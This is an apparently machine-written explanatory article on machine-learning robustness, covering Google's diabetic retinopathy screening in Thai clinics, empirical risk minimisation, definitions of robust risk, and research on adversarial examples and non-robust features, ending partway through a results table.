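# Robustness of machine-learning models to small input changes, and why choosing for average performance produces fragile models

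## How machine-learning models are trained, chosen and scored

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. Developers mostly judge a model by its average performance, which is its expected score on inputs drawn from one source. They estimate this as the mean score over a set of test examples. A model is robust, roughly, if its performance stays stable when its inputs vary in ways that should not matter, such as a little blur in a photograph or a typing error in a question. Models with excellent average performance often lack robustness, and much of the research on robustness is about whether the usual way of training and choosing models is part of the cause.

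### A screening system in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and some 200 retinal specialists, so nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures elsewhere for grading. Google built a model to grade them. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared the model with the ophthalmologists, nurses and technician who normally did the grading, using photographs from all thirteen of the country's health regions. The model caught 97% of the images that showed disease serious enough to refer, while the human graders caught 74% (the sensitivity). The model correctly cleared 96% of the images without such disease, and the graders 98% (the specificity).

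Google then put the system into eleven clinics. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it and interviewed them. They found that the clinics could not always produce images of the quality the model required. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. *AI in the "Real World"* (Okolo, 2020) notes that many clinics had no room suited to taking better ones.

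To protect the system's accuracy, its designers had set it to return no grade for images below a quality threshold, so it rejected these photographs rather than misreading them. Nurses retook pictures, and patients whose images failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, sometimes when the nurse could see no sign of disease. According to Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the team later changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images first.

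The earlier test probably gave no warning because it excluded ungradable images. An unfamiliar population does not explain it, since the photographs came from the same national programme. Of 29,943 images, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues left out 4,595, about 15%, because the model, the human grader or both had classed them as ungradable, and they acknowledged that this may have inflated the model's results. The practice is common. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a survey in which nearly 31 studies of such systems had dropped ungradable images before reporting results. Yet the share of such images varies widely between settings. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) gives rejection rates of 8% to 39% for Thailand.

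Despite these problems, the system did well in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), a trial that screened Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020. Its accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%, against 93.5% for retina specialists. Google Research now counts over one million screenings with the model. The high score was accurate, but it covered only the photographs that had passed the filter, and a clinic also has to deal with the rest.

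### Loss and training

Mathematically, a model is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an input $x$ and returns an output. For the retinopathy system, $x$ is the grid of numbers that makes up a photograph, and the output is the model's confidence in each grade of severity, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The parameters $\theta$ are the adjustable numbers inside the function. A modern neural network has millions or billions of them.

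Training uses a loss, written $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$, to measure how wrong the output $f_\theta(x)$ is when the correct answer is $y$. A common loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct answer. If the correct grade is "severe" and the model gives it a confidence of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a much larger loss than hesitant ones.

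Given $n$ examples with known answers, training looks for the parameters that make the mean loss as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

*Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) describes empirical risk minimisation as the usual way of estimating models from labelled data. In practice, a computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower the batch's loss, moves all the parameters a small step in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times.

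The word "empirical" marks a substitution. What a developer wants is a low expected loss over all the inputs that the source could produce, including those nobody has collected:

$$R(f_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution, which gives the probability that the source produces each possible pair of input and answer. This quantity is the standard risk, the expected loss on unmodified inputs. Nobody can compute it because $P$ is unknown, so the mean loss over the training examples takes its place.

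Every example has the same weight, $1/n$, in the mean loss, so lowering the loss by 0.01 on each of a thousand easy photographs reduces the mean as much as lowering it by 10 on a single hard one. The mean also doesn't measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.

### Held-out tests and the choice among candidates

A model with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will do well on anything else. Developers therefore score the finished model on a held-out test set, which contains examples from the same source that they kept out of training.

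If a model classifies 95% of 10,000 test images correctly, its true accuracy on images from that source will be within about 0.4 percentage points of the measured figure 19 times in 20. This calculation holds only if the test examples and the inputs the model will later meet are independent draws from the same distribution $P$, which is called the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption. If the clinic's photographs come from a different distribution, a larger test set drawn from $P$ will give a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy on $P$, but not of its accuracy on the clinic's photographs.

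Ben Braiek and Khomh judge that the assumption fails in most cases, because the possible inputs are practically endless while a dataset is finite and reflects how somebody put it together. Good performance in development followed by poor performance in use is common enough that engineers have a name for the gap, train-serving skew. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, include the Thai clinics among their examples of it. They treat good performance on new data from the training source as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

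A model's score also depends on the reference answers used to mark it. In the Thai test, a panel of specialists decided the correct grade mainly where the model and the human grader disagreed, and checked only a sample of the cases where they agreed. Some of the agreed grades were wrong. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues estimated that a full check would have lowered the model's sensitivity from 0.97 to 0.86 and the graders' from 0.73 to 0.61, leaving the model still ahead.

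Developers also use scores to choose between models. They usually train dozens for a project, which differ in the design of the network, the size of the training steps, the number of passes through the data or just the random numbers from which the parameters start. They compare these models on another held-out portion of the data, the validation set, and keep the one with the best mean score. The validation set is separate from the test set because the best of many noisy scores usually owes a little to luck, and scoring the chosen model on fresh data removes that bias from the final figure.

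Research communities also choose models by average score, using public benchmarks and leaderboards. A benchmark is a shared test with fixed questions and a fixed scoring method, and a leaderboard ranks models by their result on it, usually a single mean. Image-recognition researchers used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in a thousand categories, as a benchmark for years. They built on the designs that rose on its leaderboard, so choosing by average score shaped whole families of models as well as individual ones.

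### Data gathered in bulk

Modern training sets are large, and most consist of unstructured images and text, often gathered from the web, with little or no description of what each item contains. Even when a photograph is labelled, the label gives the correct answer without the reasons for it. An ophthalmologist who marks a retina as "moderate" has looked at leaking or blocked blood vessels, but the training example records only the pixels and the word. If photographs from one hospital have a slightly different tint, and that hospital treats sicker patients, the tint also predicts the label. Because the dataset doesn't specify which patterns matter, empirical risk minimisation will use the tint to whatever extent that lowers the mean loss.

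Developers do curate images to some extent. *Reproduction study using public data* (2019) notes that ophthalmologists graded every training and test image for Google's original retinopathy algorithm for quality as well as for disease. It also quotes an estimate that only about 75% of the images in a large public collection of retinal photographs are gradable, which suggests that out-of-focus and badly exposed pictures are common in this work and not peculiar to Thailand. Drawing on their years in clinics, Google's developers argue in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* that the quality of data matters more than its volume, and that training data should reflect the diversity of the real world, including differences in image quality.

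That kind of attention is possible when the inputs are all photographs of retinas and the task is one diagnosis, but it is much harder with billions of web pages.

### Language models

The models behind chatbots fit the same scheme and are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the input is a stretch of text and the correct answer is the next token, a word or a piece of a word. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that followed. Because the correct answers are already in the text, no one has to label it, and developers can apply empirical risk minimisation to trillions of tokens by minimising the mean loss over them.

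Fine-tuning continues training the same parameters on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. Some of this training uses example requests with good replies, with the same loss as before. In another part, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the mean score. The examples are no longer fixed in advance, but the target is still an average over a pool of requests.

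Models are also scored on their average performance. A typical language-model benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions, each in a single wording and layout, and the published result is the percentage of correct answers.

### Where the errors lie

A model's mean error depends on how many errors it makes and how large they are, but not on which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose two models grade the same 1,000 retinal photographs, 900 well lit and 100 dim, and both must grade every photograph.

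| | Wrong among 900 well-lit | Wrong among 100 dim | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 36 | 4 | 96.0% |
| Model B | 9 | 31 | 96.0% |

Model A is wrong on 4% of the photographs, well-lit and dim alike. Model B is wrong on 1% of the well-lit ones and 31% of the dim ones. In a clinic where half the photographs are dim, A would be right 96% of the time and B only 84%. Both models scored 96% on the test, so the test score is no reason to prefer A. If B had graded one more well-lit photograph correctly, it would have scored 96.1% and ranked first.

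In the Thai data, about 88% of the images showed no retinopathy or only a mild form, so a program that always answered "no referral" would have been 88% accurate while missing every patient who needed referral for the disease. Medical studies therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately. But sensitivity is itself a mean over all the diseased images. The model's sensitivity was 0.97 for the whole country but ranged from 0.89 in one region to 0.99 in another, so it missed about one diseased image in nine in the first region and fewer than one in a hundred in the second. Some of this spread may be chance, because several regions supplied few diseased images. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues also found that the model's false alarms were unevenly spread, and that its specificity was much lower than the human graders' where its confidence was below 0.7.

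Splitting the score by region or lighting exposes errors of this kind, but only if someone recorded the region or lighting. No split can show how a model responds to small changes in a photograph, because a test set normally contains each photograph only once, with its original focus and exposure. A model could grade all 1,000 photographs correctly and score 100%, yet change its answer on hundreds of them after a slight blur.

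## What it means for a model to be robust

Calling a model robust means little until someone specifies what has to stay stable and under which changes. A retinopathy model that keeps its grades under a slight blur may still lose accuracy with a different camera. Freiesleben and Grote therefore define robustness as a relation with four parts. The target is the thing that should stay stable, and the modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. The target is robust to the modifier if no change in the domain moves it by more than the tolerance:

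$$\text{for all } m \in D_M:\quad d_T\big(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m\big) \le \alpha_T$$

Here $T$ is the target, $M$ the modifier, $D_M$ the domain, $\alpha_T$ the tolerance, and $d_T$ a measure of distance between two values of the target. The expression $do(M)=m$ comes from research on causality and means that someone sets the modifier to $m$ without directly changing anything else. Suppose hospitals with portable X-ray machines also treat sicker patients. Comparing a model's accuracy across hospitals would mix the effect of the machine with that of the illness, whereas the formula concerns how accuracy would change if only the machine were different. The change can be hypothetical, as long as the target would stay stable if someone made it.

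The table fills in the four parts for an image system and a language system.

| | Chest X-ray classifier | Question-answering model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Share of COVID-19 cases it detects | Its answer |
| Modifier | X-ray machine | Wording of the question |
| Domain | Machines in the hospitals that will use it | Rewordings with the same meaning |
| Tolerance | Two percentage points | No change |

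The X-ray classifier is Freiesleben and Grote's running example, but the tolerance here is only an illustration. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya report a case that fits the second column. They showed a photograph to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, and asked, "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" It answered "yes". When they asked "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?", it answered "no". With a tolerance of zero, one such change is enough for the model to fail.

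How much change in performance is acceptable depends on the model's use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow less in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Their definition counts improvements as changes too. Ben Braiek and Khomh adapt it for deployed models so that only a loss of performance matters. This is usually what a developer wants, since an increase in accuracy from a hospital's sharper scanner, for example, would not be a problem.

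### Average and worst-case risk

To turn the definition into a number, let $S(x)$ be the perturbation set of an input $x$, meaning the variations of $x$ under which performance should stay stable, including $x$ itself. Let $Q(x)$ be a way of drawing variations from that set at random, such as a blur of random strength. The standard risk is $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)]$, as before, and three other quantities are in common use beside it:

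$$\text{mean risk under random variation:}\quad R_{\text{mean}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim Q(x)}\big[\ell(f(x'),y)\big]$$

$$\text{robust risk:}\quad R_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

$$\text{flip rate:}\quad F(f)=\Pr\nolimits_{x'\sim Q(x)}\big[f(x')\neq f(x)\big]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the three risks are error rates. Robust risk is then the share of inputs for which at least one variation produces a wrong answer, so it cannot be lower than the standard risk or the mean risk. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines the perturbation set as every input within a fixed distance of $x$, and the choice of distance is part of the specification.

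The flip rate needs no correct answers, so a developer can measure it on unlabelled data. But it counts a corrected mistake the same as a new one. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted test pictures slightly and asked a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, the same multiple-choice questions. The shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. Accuracy reflects only the net loss of 76 right answers, although 1,312 answers had moved between right and wrong.

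Measured robustness also depends on whether we count variations or inputs. Wani and colleagues tested a model on pictures that had been shifted, cropped, rescaled, rotated or overlaid with text. They found that 7.9% of the variations changed the model's answer, but 37.6% of the pictures had at least one variation that did. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern in five open models, where 4% to 9% of variations changed the answer and 23% to 52% of pictures were affected at least once.

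Robust risk is usually impossible to compute exactly. Even a small image of a handwritten digit can have more than $10^{200}$ neighbours (Mu and Lim, 2025, *Get Global Guarantees*). A search for a harmful variation may miss one, which makes the model seem more robust than it is, while a mathematical proof of stability may fail for inputs that are stable. Some researchers instead require only that the share of neighbours the model gets wrong stay below a chosen limit. This requirement, called probabilistic robustness, lies between the mean and the worst case.

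### Ten variants of each input

Suppose a developer makes ten variants of each of 1,000 inputs, and the model answers 93% of the 10,000 variants correctly. The share of inputs it gets right on all ten variants depends on how its 700 errors are spread across the inputs.

If a model is tested on ten variants of each of 1,000 inputs and is right 93% of the time, it makes 700 errors. The number of inputs it gets right on all ten variants depends on how those errors are distributed. If a model that fails on one variant of an input always fails on all ten, the errors fall on 70 inputs and the other 930 have none. If errors are independent and every variant is equally hard, the chance of getting all ten right is $0.93^{10}$, or about 48%. If no two errors fall on the same input, 700 inputs have one error each and only 300 have none.

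| How the errors fall | Mean risk | Right on all ten | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always coincide | 7% | 93% | 7% |
| Independent | 7% | 48% | 52% |
| Never coincide | 7% | 30% | 70% |

If a model has a mean error rate $e$ across $k$ variants of each input, the share of inputs for which it is right on every variant can be anywhere from $1-ke$ (or zero, if that is negative) to $1-e$. The average therefore does not determine worst-case accuracy, and the range widens as $k$ grows until the lower bound reaches zero.

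Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMath*, measured both figures on real models. They wrote 501 mathematics questions as programs that could vary the numbers, graphs or colours, and generated ten versions of each question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model when prompts included no worked examples, answered 64.8% of the versions correctly but got only 35.3% of the questions right in all ten. If its errors had been independent, the second figure would have been about 1%. The errors were therefore heavily concentrated in certain questions, presumably because the model found some much harder than others, but it still failed at least one version of nearly two-thirds of the questions.

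In these tests the correct answer often changes from one version to the next, so a robust model has to stay correct rather than keep giving the same answer. A flip rate, which measures how often the model's answer changes, would therefore not measure robustness here.

### Generalisation, calibration, repeatability and security

A held-out test measures how well a model generalises to new photographs from the same source, whereas a robustness test can alter a single photograph. Some researchers also use the term "out-of-distribution generalisation" for good performance on data from other sources. Freiesleben and Grote object that this term does not specify which sources count or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. It also covers only performance, while a claim of robustness can be about something else, such as the explanation a system gives for its decision.

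Calibration is a match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model is correct on 80% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. If it gives that confidence to every photograph in a set, it could be right on 80% of them before a slight blur and on a different 80% afterwards, and it would be calibrated both times. A model's answers can also be unstable when it is not nearly undecided. In the butterfly example, small shifts of the picture changed the model's probability by large amounts, rather than just moving it back and forth across 0.5. Freiesleben and Grote add that estimates of uncertainty weight each situation by its likelihood, while their definition of robustness gives equal weight to every change in the domain. A rare failure may therefore hardly affect an estimate of uncertainty and still mean that the model is not robust by their definition.

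Repeatability is how consistently a model answers when the input does not change. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same question can receive different answers. To measure this, Zou and colleagues asked four models each question five times. They found that 92% to 99% of the answers agreed with the first, so most of the failures were not due to chance. For example, the researchers showed GPT-4o a graph of $|x-a|$, which has a sharp corner at $x=a$, and asked whether the function was differentiable at $x=0$. The model often placed the corner at zero even when it was elsewhere, and it repeated the mistake when they asked again. For 21.8% of the questions, GPT-4o could solve some versions but failed others every time.

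Security depends on what an attacker knows, can reach and wants to achieve. Robust risk is relevant to security because an attacker can search for the worst variation of an input, but it does not cover attacks that leave the input alone and corrupt the training data. Bad variations can also arise by accident, without an attacker. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that adversarial examples matter beyond security because a model that is open to them must be relying on something that is not a sound basis for its decision, such as the presence of a tennis ball when telling cats from dogs.

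### Stable but useless

The program that always answers "no referral" has a flip rate of zero under any change. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, its robustness is trivial, because the modifier has no effect on the target.

Robust risk is a somewhat better measure because it counts wrong answers, not just changed ones. On the Thai images, the program that ignores the photograph has a robust risk of about 12%, the same as its standard risk. If a real model is wrong on 4% of unmodified images and some slight blur can make it answer wrongly on another 10%, its robust risk is 14%, so it would rank below the program on robust risk alone. A low robust risk is useful only if the standard risk is also low and, in medicine, the sensitivity is acceptable.

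### What counts as small

Researchers usually define a small change to an image using a norm, a formula for the size of the change. The $\ell_0$ norm counts how many pixels differ, the $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed pixel values, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. A norm makes the perturbation set exact, but it doesn't always match human judgement of how small a change is.

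A small change to an image's pixels can change the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of the image's 784 pixels. They also pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch in a photograph, then added random noise of the same $\ell_2$ size to the original and found that the noise was imperceptible. A model that labels the original correctly and ignores every change of that size would still label the image "goldfinch" after the pineapple was added.

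Other changes alter many pixel values without changing the correct answer. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) notes that two nearly identical situations can produce images that are far apart mathematically, because pixels of the same colour no longer line up. Even the barely visible two-pixel shift that changed the model's answer about the butterflies alters pixel values wherever the picture has an edge or a texture. Text has the same problem. Adding "not" to an instruction adds only three letters but reverses its meaning, while a rewording may change nearly every word and preserve the meaning.

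A perfect distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Suppose a distance always placed two images with the same correct label closer together than two images with different labels. Anyone with one labelled example of each class could then classify any new image correctly by finding the nearest example. Since nobody has a perfect classifier for such tasks, every practical perturbation set is an approximation.

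The set also depends on the task. Rosenfeld and colleagues rotated pictures by 30 degrees in either direction and noted that this could rightly change the answer to "Is the ball on the left blue?" but not to "Is there an elephant in the room?"

Leaving the size of the change open doesn't help either. Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, build a logic in which a classification is robust at an input if it holds throughout some neighbourhood of that input, however small. This is convenient for proofs, but a model whose scores vary continuously meets the condition wherever two classes don't tie for first place. Zhao instead measures how far an input can move before the answer changes, which is called its local robust radius:

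$$\rho_f(x)=\inf\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\}$$

A larger radius is better only up to the point where the correct answer changes.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A model can also be too stable. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call a model excessively invariant if its output stays the same when content relevant to the task changes. To look for such cases, they built an image classifier that could run backwards, from its final layer to an image. Its error rate on ImageNet was close to that of standard networks. The final layer contained scores for the thousand classes and many other numbers that the classifier did not use. The researchers combined the class scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the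 classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all thousand classes as it gave the first. A similar attack worked on ResNet-152, a conventional network.

Those images could differ from the originals by any amount. Tramèr and colleagues showed that the problem also occurs within the small distances used in robustness research, and that attempts to make models robust can worsen it. They edited handwritten digits, within a set limit, so that people would read them as different digits, then asked 40 people to label them. One model they tested was proven to classify at least 87% of test images correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). On 100 automatically edited images within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On images the researchers edited by hand, it agreed with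 the human labels on only 12%.

The proof was correct, but it assumed that the right answer stayed the same throughout the perturbation set. An ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of the automatic edits that had changed the digit, while five models designed for robustness agreed on 8% to 27%. The experiments used only handwritten digits, because no one could then train comparably robust models on more complex images. They therefore don't establish how large the effect is on other data.

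Language models can fail in a similar way. Zou and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet graphs of sine waves with different periods and asked for the period of each. The model usually answered $2\pi$, whatever the correct period was. By their count, fixed answers like this accounted for 4.1% of the questions it got wrong.

One repair is to let the correct answer vary with the input. If $o(x')$ is the answer that a competent person would give to the modified input, robust risk becomes

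$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ell\big(f(x'),\,o(x')\big)\Big]$$

This version penalises a model both for changing its answer when it shouldn't and for failing to change it when it should. However, it requires someone to know $o(x')$ for every variation, whereas the standard formula reuses the original input's label. Researchers mostly keep the standard formula and choose perturbation sets small enough that the label should stay the same.

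### One concept or several

In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues surveyed about 370 papers and judged robustness to be ill-defined, with different branches of machine learning using the term in different ways. The general definition they report concerns insensitivity to errors in a model's parameters rather than changes in its input. Mu and Lim found that even researchers who agree that the input is what varies don't agree on which measure represents robustness. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) find limitations both in definitions that apply to one input at a time and in those that cover all possible inputs.

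Freiesleben and Grote consider three explanations for this disorder. Robustness might be a loose label for unrelated phenomena, it might reduce to other concepts such as generalisation, or researchers might have different purposes. They accept only the last explanation. A maker of self-driving cars must consider deliberate attacks, while an epidemiologist who forecasts infections may have to consider that people will change their behaviour in response. Both concerns fit the same four-part definition, with the parts filled in differently.

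A shared definition is limited evidence that robustness is a single property, because a definition with four blanks can describe almost any kind of stability. If robustness were a single property, improving it in one respect should usually help in others. In the digit experiments, however, models that were more stable against small pixel changes made more errors on edits that altered the digit. Results can also differ when only the target changes. Wani and colleagues found that overlaid text could leave a model's answer intact while substantially changing its internal representation of the picture.

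Other researchers treat robustness as a family of properties. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, argue that even the narrower term "adversarial example" covers several different limitations, some perhaps still undiscovered. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, brings several robustness phenomena into one geometric theory but calls them "linked but non-identical", which is probably the safest reading of the evidence. Freiesleben and Grote's definition gives claims about robustness a common form and makes missing details easier to spot, but a model that passes a test under one set of details has to be tested separately under another.

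## Why choosing for the average favours fragile features

The case that average scores lead developers to fragile models is an argument with four premises:

1. Training and selection both reward the mean score on one distribution.
2. Data gathered in bulk contain patterns that predict the answer well on average but stop working, or point the wrong way, after a small change to the input.
3. Models trained on such data use those patterns.
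4. A held-out test from the same source neither penalises a model for using them nor reveals that it does.

Therefore, the model that developers choose tends to be fragile.

The conclusion is only a tendency, because choosing by average score would produce a robust model if the most predictive patterns in a dataset were also the most stable. The first premise mostly describes ordinary practice. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) adds that accuracy on one distribution rewards sensitivity to every predictive correlation, including those that break when conditions change. The fourth premise follows almost directly from the i.i.d. assumption, since test data from the same source as the training data contain the same patterns. Researchers disagree mainly about whether real data contain these brittle patterns and how far networks depend on them.

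### A fragile rule with the higher score

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task simple enough to calculate by hand. A model has to predict a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, from a list of numbers called features. The first feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Suppose there are 900 other features, each equal to $0.1y$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

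Any one of these weak features is nearly useless, because its sign matches the label only 54% of the time. But the noise largely cancels when a model averages all 900. The average has a mean of $0.1y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{900}$, or about 0.033, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the sign of the average is correct with probability

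$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1}{1/30}\right)=\Phi(3)\approx 99.87\%.$$

Suppose an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.2 in the direction opposite to the label. The mean of the average becomes $-0.1y$, and the accuracy falls to $\Phi(-3)$, or 0.13%. A shift of 0.2 cannot change the sign of $x_1$, so a rule that uses only that feature is still 95% accurate.

| Rule | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy after the shift |
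|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the 900 weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Best possible combination of both | 99.95% | 0.6% |

A developer who compared the first two rules on a held-out test would choose the average of the weak features, which makes about one thirty-seventh as many errors. The best possible combination of the strong and weak features is even more accurate and almost as fragile, because the weak features together carry far more evidence than the strong one. The problem would remain even if the strong feature matched the label 99.9% of the time. It would then beat the average of the weak features, but the best combination of both would be more accurate still, and the shift would cut that combination's accuracy to about 3%.

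Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer rule escapes. Let $p$ be the probability that the strong feature is correct and $\eta$ the size of the weak features' mean, here 0.95 and 0.1. If a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, and an attacker can shift each feature by $2\eta$ or more, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p=0.95$, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 99.87% standard accuracy can have at most 2.6%. A classifier with 95% standard accuracy can also have 95% robust accuracy, as the single-feature rule does.

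The proof depends on the shifted weak features looking exactly as they would if the label were the opposite one. In a typical attacked input, the strong feature therefore indicates the true label and the weak features indicate the wrong one. Some ordinary inputs look the same, but in those the weak features are right and the strong one is wrong. No classifier can distinguish the two cases. To exceed 95% accuracy on ordinary inputs, a classifier has to follow the weak features in some of these conflicts. Such conflicts make up 5% of ordinary inputs and 95% of attacked ones, so each percentage point of accuracy gained on ordinary inputs lowers accuracy on attacked inputs by 19 points.

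More training data would not remove the conflict, because it is part of the data distribution itself. The theorem covers only this task, so it does not establish whether accuracy and robustness must conflict in real tasks.

Tsipras and colleagues also checked that training finds the fragile rule. They used a version of the task with slightly stronger weak features (a mean of at least 0.133 if there are 900) and a soft-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. They proved that minimising its ordinary expected loss gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while minimising the worst-case loss gives an accuracy of $p$ on both. In an experiment with handwritten digits, ordinary training of a linear classifier gave weight even to features that were only weakly correlated with the label, while training against attacks gave those features no weight.

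The shift of 0.2 is only a fifth of the noise in any single feature, but the shifts to all 900 features are coordinated and together move the input a straight-line distance of 6, the whole distance between the centres of the two classes. Adding or subtracting 0.2 at random for each feature would leave the accuracy at 99.84%, so the example demonstrates fragility to a coordinated change rather than to noise. A fault can cause a coordinated change too, without an attacker who knows the label. If a fault lowered every weak feature by 0.2, as a darker exposure might lower every pixel, nearly all the inputs labelled $+1$ would be misclassified and overall accuracy would fall to about 50%.

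### Brittle patterns in photographs

The designers of a constructed task choose its features, so the task cannot show whether real data contains similar ones. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to show that ordinary image collections contain patterns like the 900 weak features and that networks learn them. The paper introduced the non-robust-feature account of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, through deliberate search, to make a model get them wrong.

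They define a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change in the perturbation set $S(x)$:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,\phi(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x'\in S(x)}y\,\phi(x')\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

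A non-robust feature is useful, but its correlation with the label disappears or reverses under the worst change. In the artificial task, shifts of up to 0.2 reduce the strong feature's correlation from 0.9 to 0.7 and a weak feature's from about 0.1 to about $-0.1$. Ordinary training does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, because the mean loss depends only on how useful a feature is on unmodified inputs.

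Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first trained an ordinary network. For each training image, they then picked a class at random, altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and stored the result under the new label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a second network from scratch on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unmodified photographs with their correct labels.

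The second network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training. The alterations were almost the only thing connecting the training images to their labels. If they had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second could not have learned from them how to classify the test photographs.

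A second version of the experiment addresses the possible objection that the alterations made each picture look very slightly more like its new class in ways people could recognise. The researchers chose the new class by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, became a "cat". The visible content of each picture then predicts its training label perfectly, but a network that learned to use it would call real dogs cats and score worse than chance. The networks still reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet photographs, so they had learned the brittle patterns even though an easily visible alternative was available. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and obtained 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the second.

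Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the brittle patterns from the data. They started with an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on the worst variations found for each example instead of the example itself. For each training image, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer responded the same way to both, then gave the adjusted picture the original image's label. The new images should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. As a control, they built a second set in the same way using an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each set without adversarial training.

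The table gives the results of Crawford and colleagues' replication on CIFAR-10. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 3 or 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training images and method | Unmodified images | Attack of 3 levels | Attack of 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
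| Images rebuilt from the ordinary network, ordinary training | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Images rebuilt from the robust network, ordinary training | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
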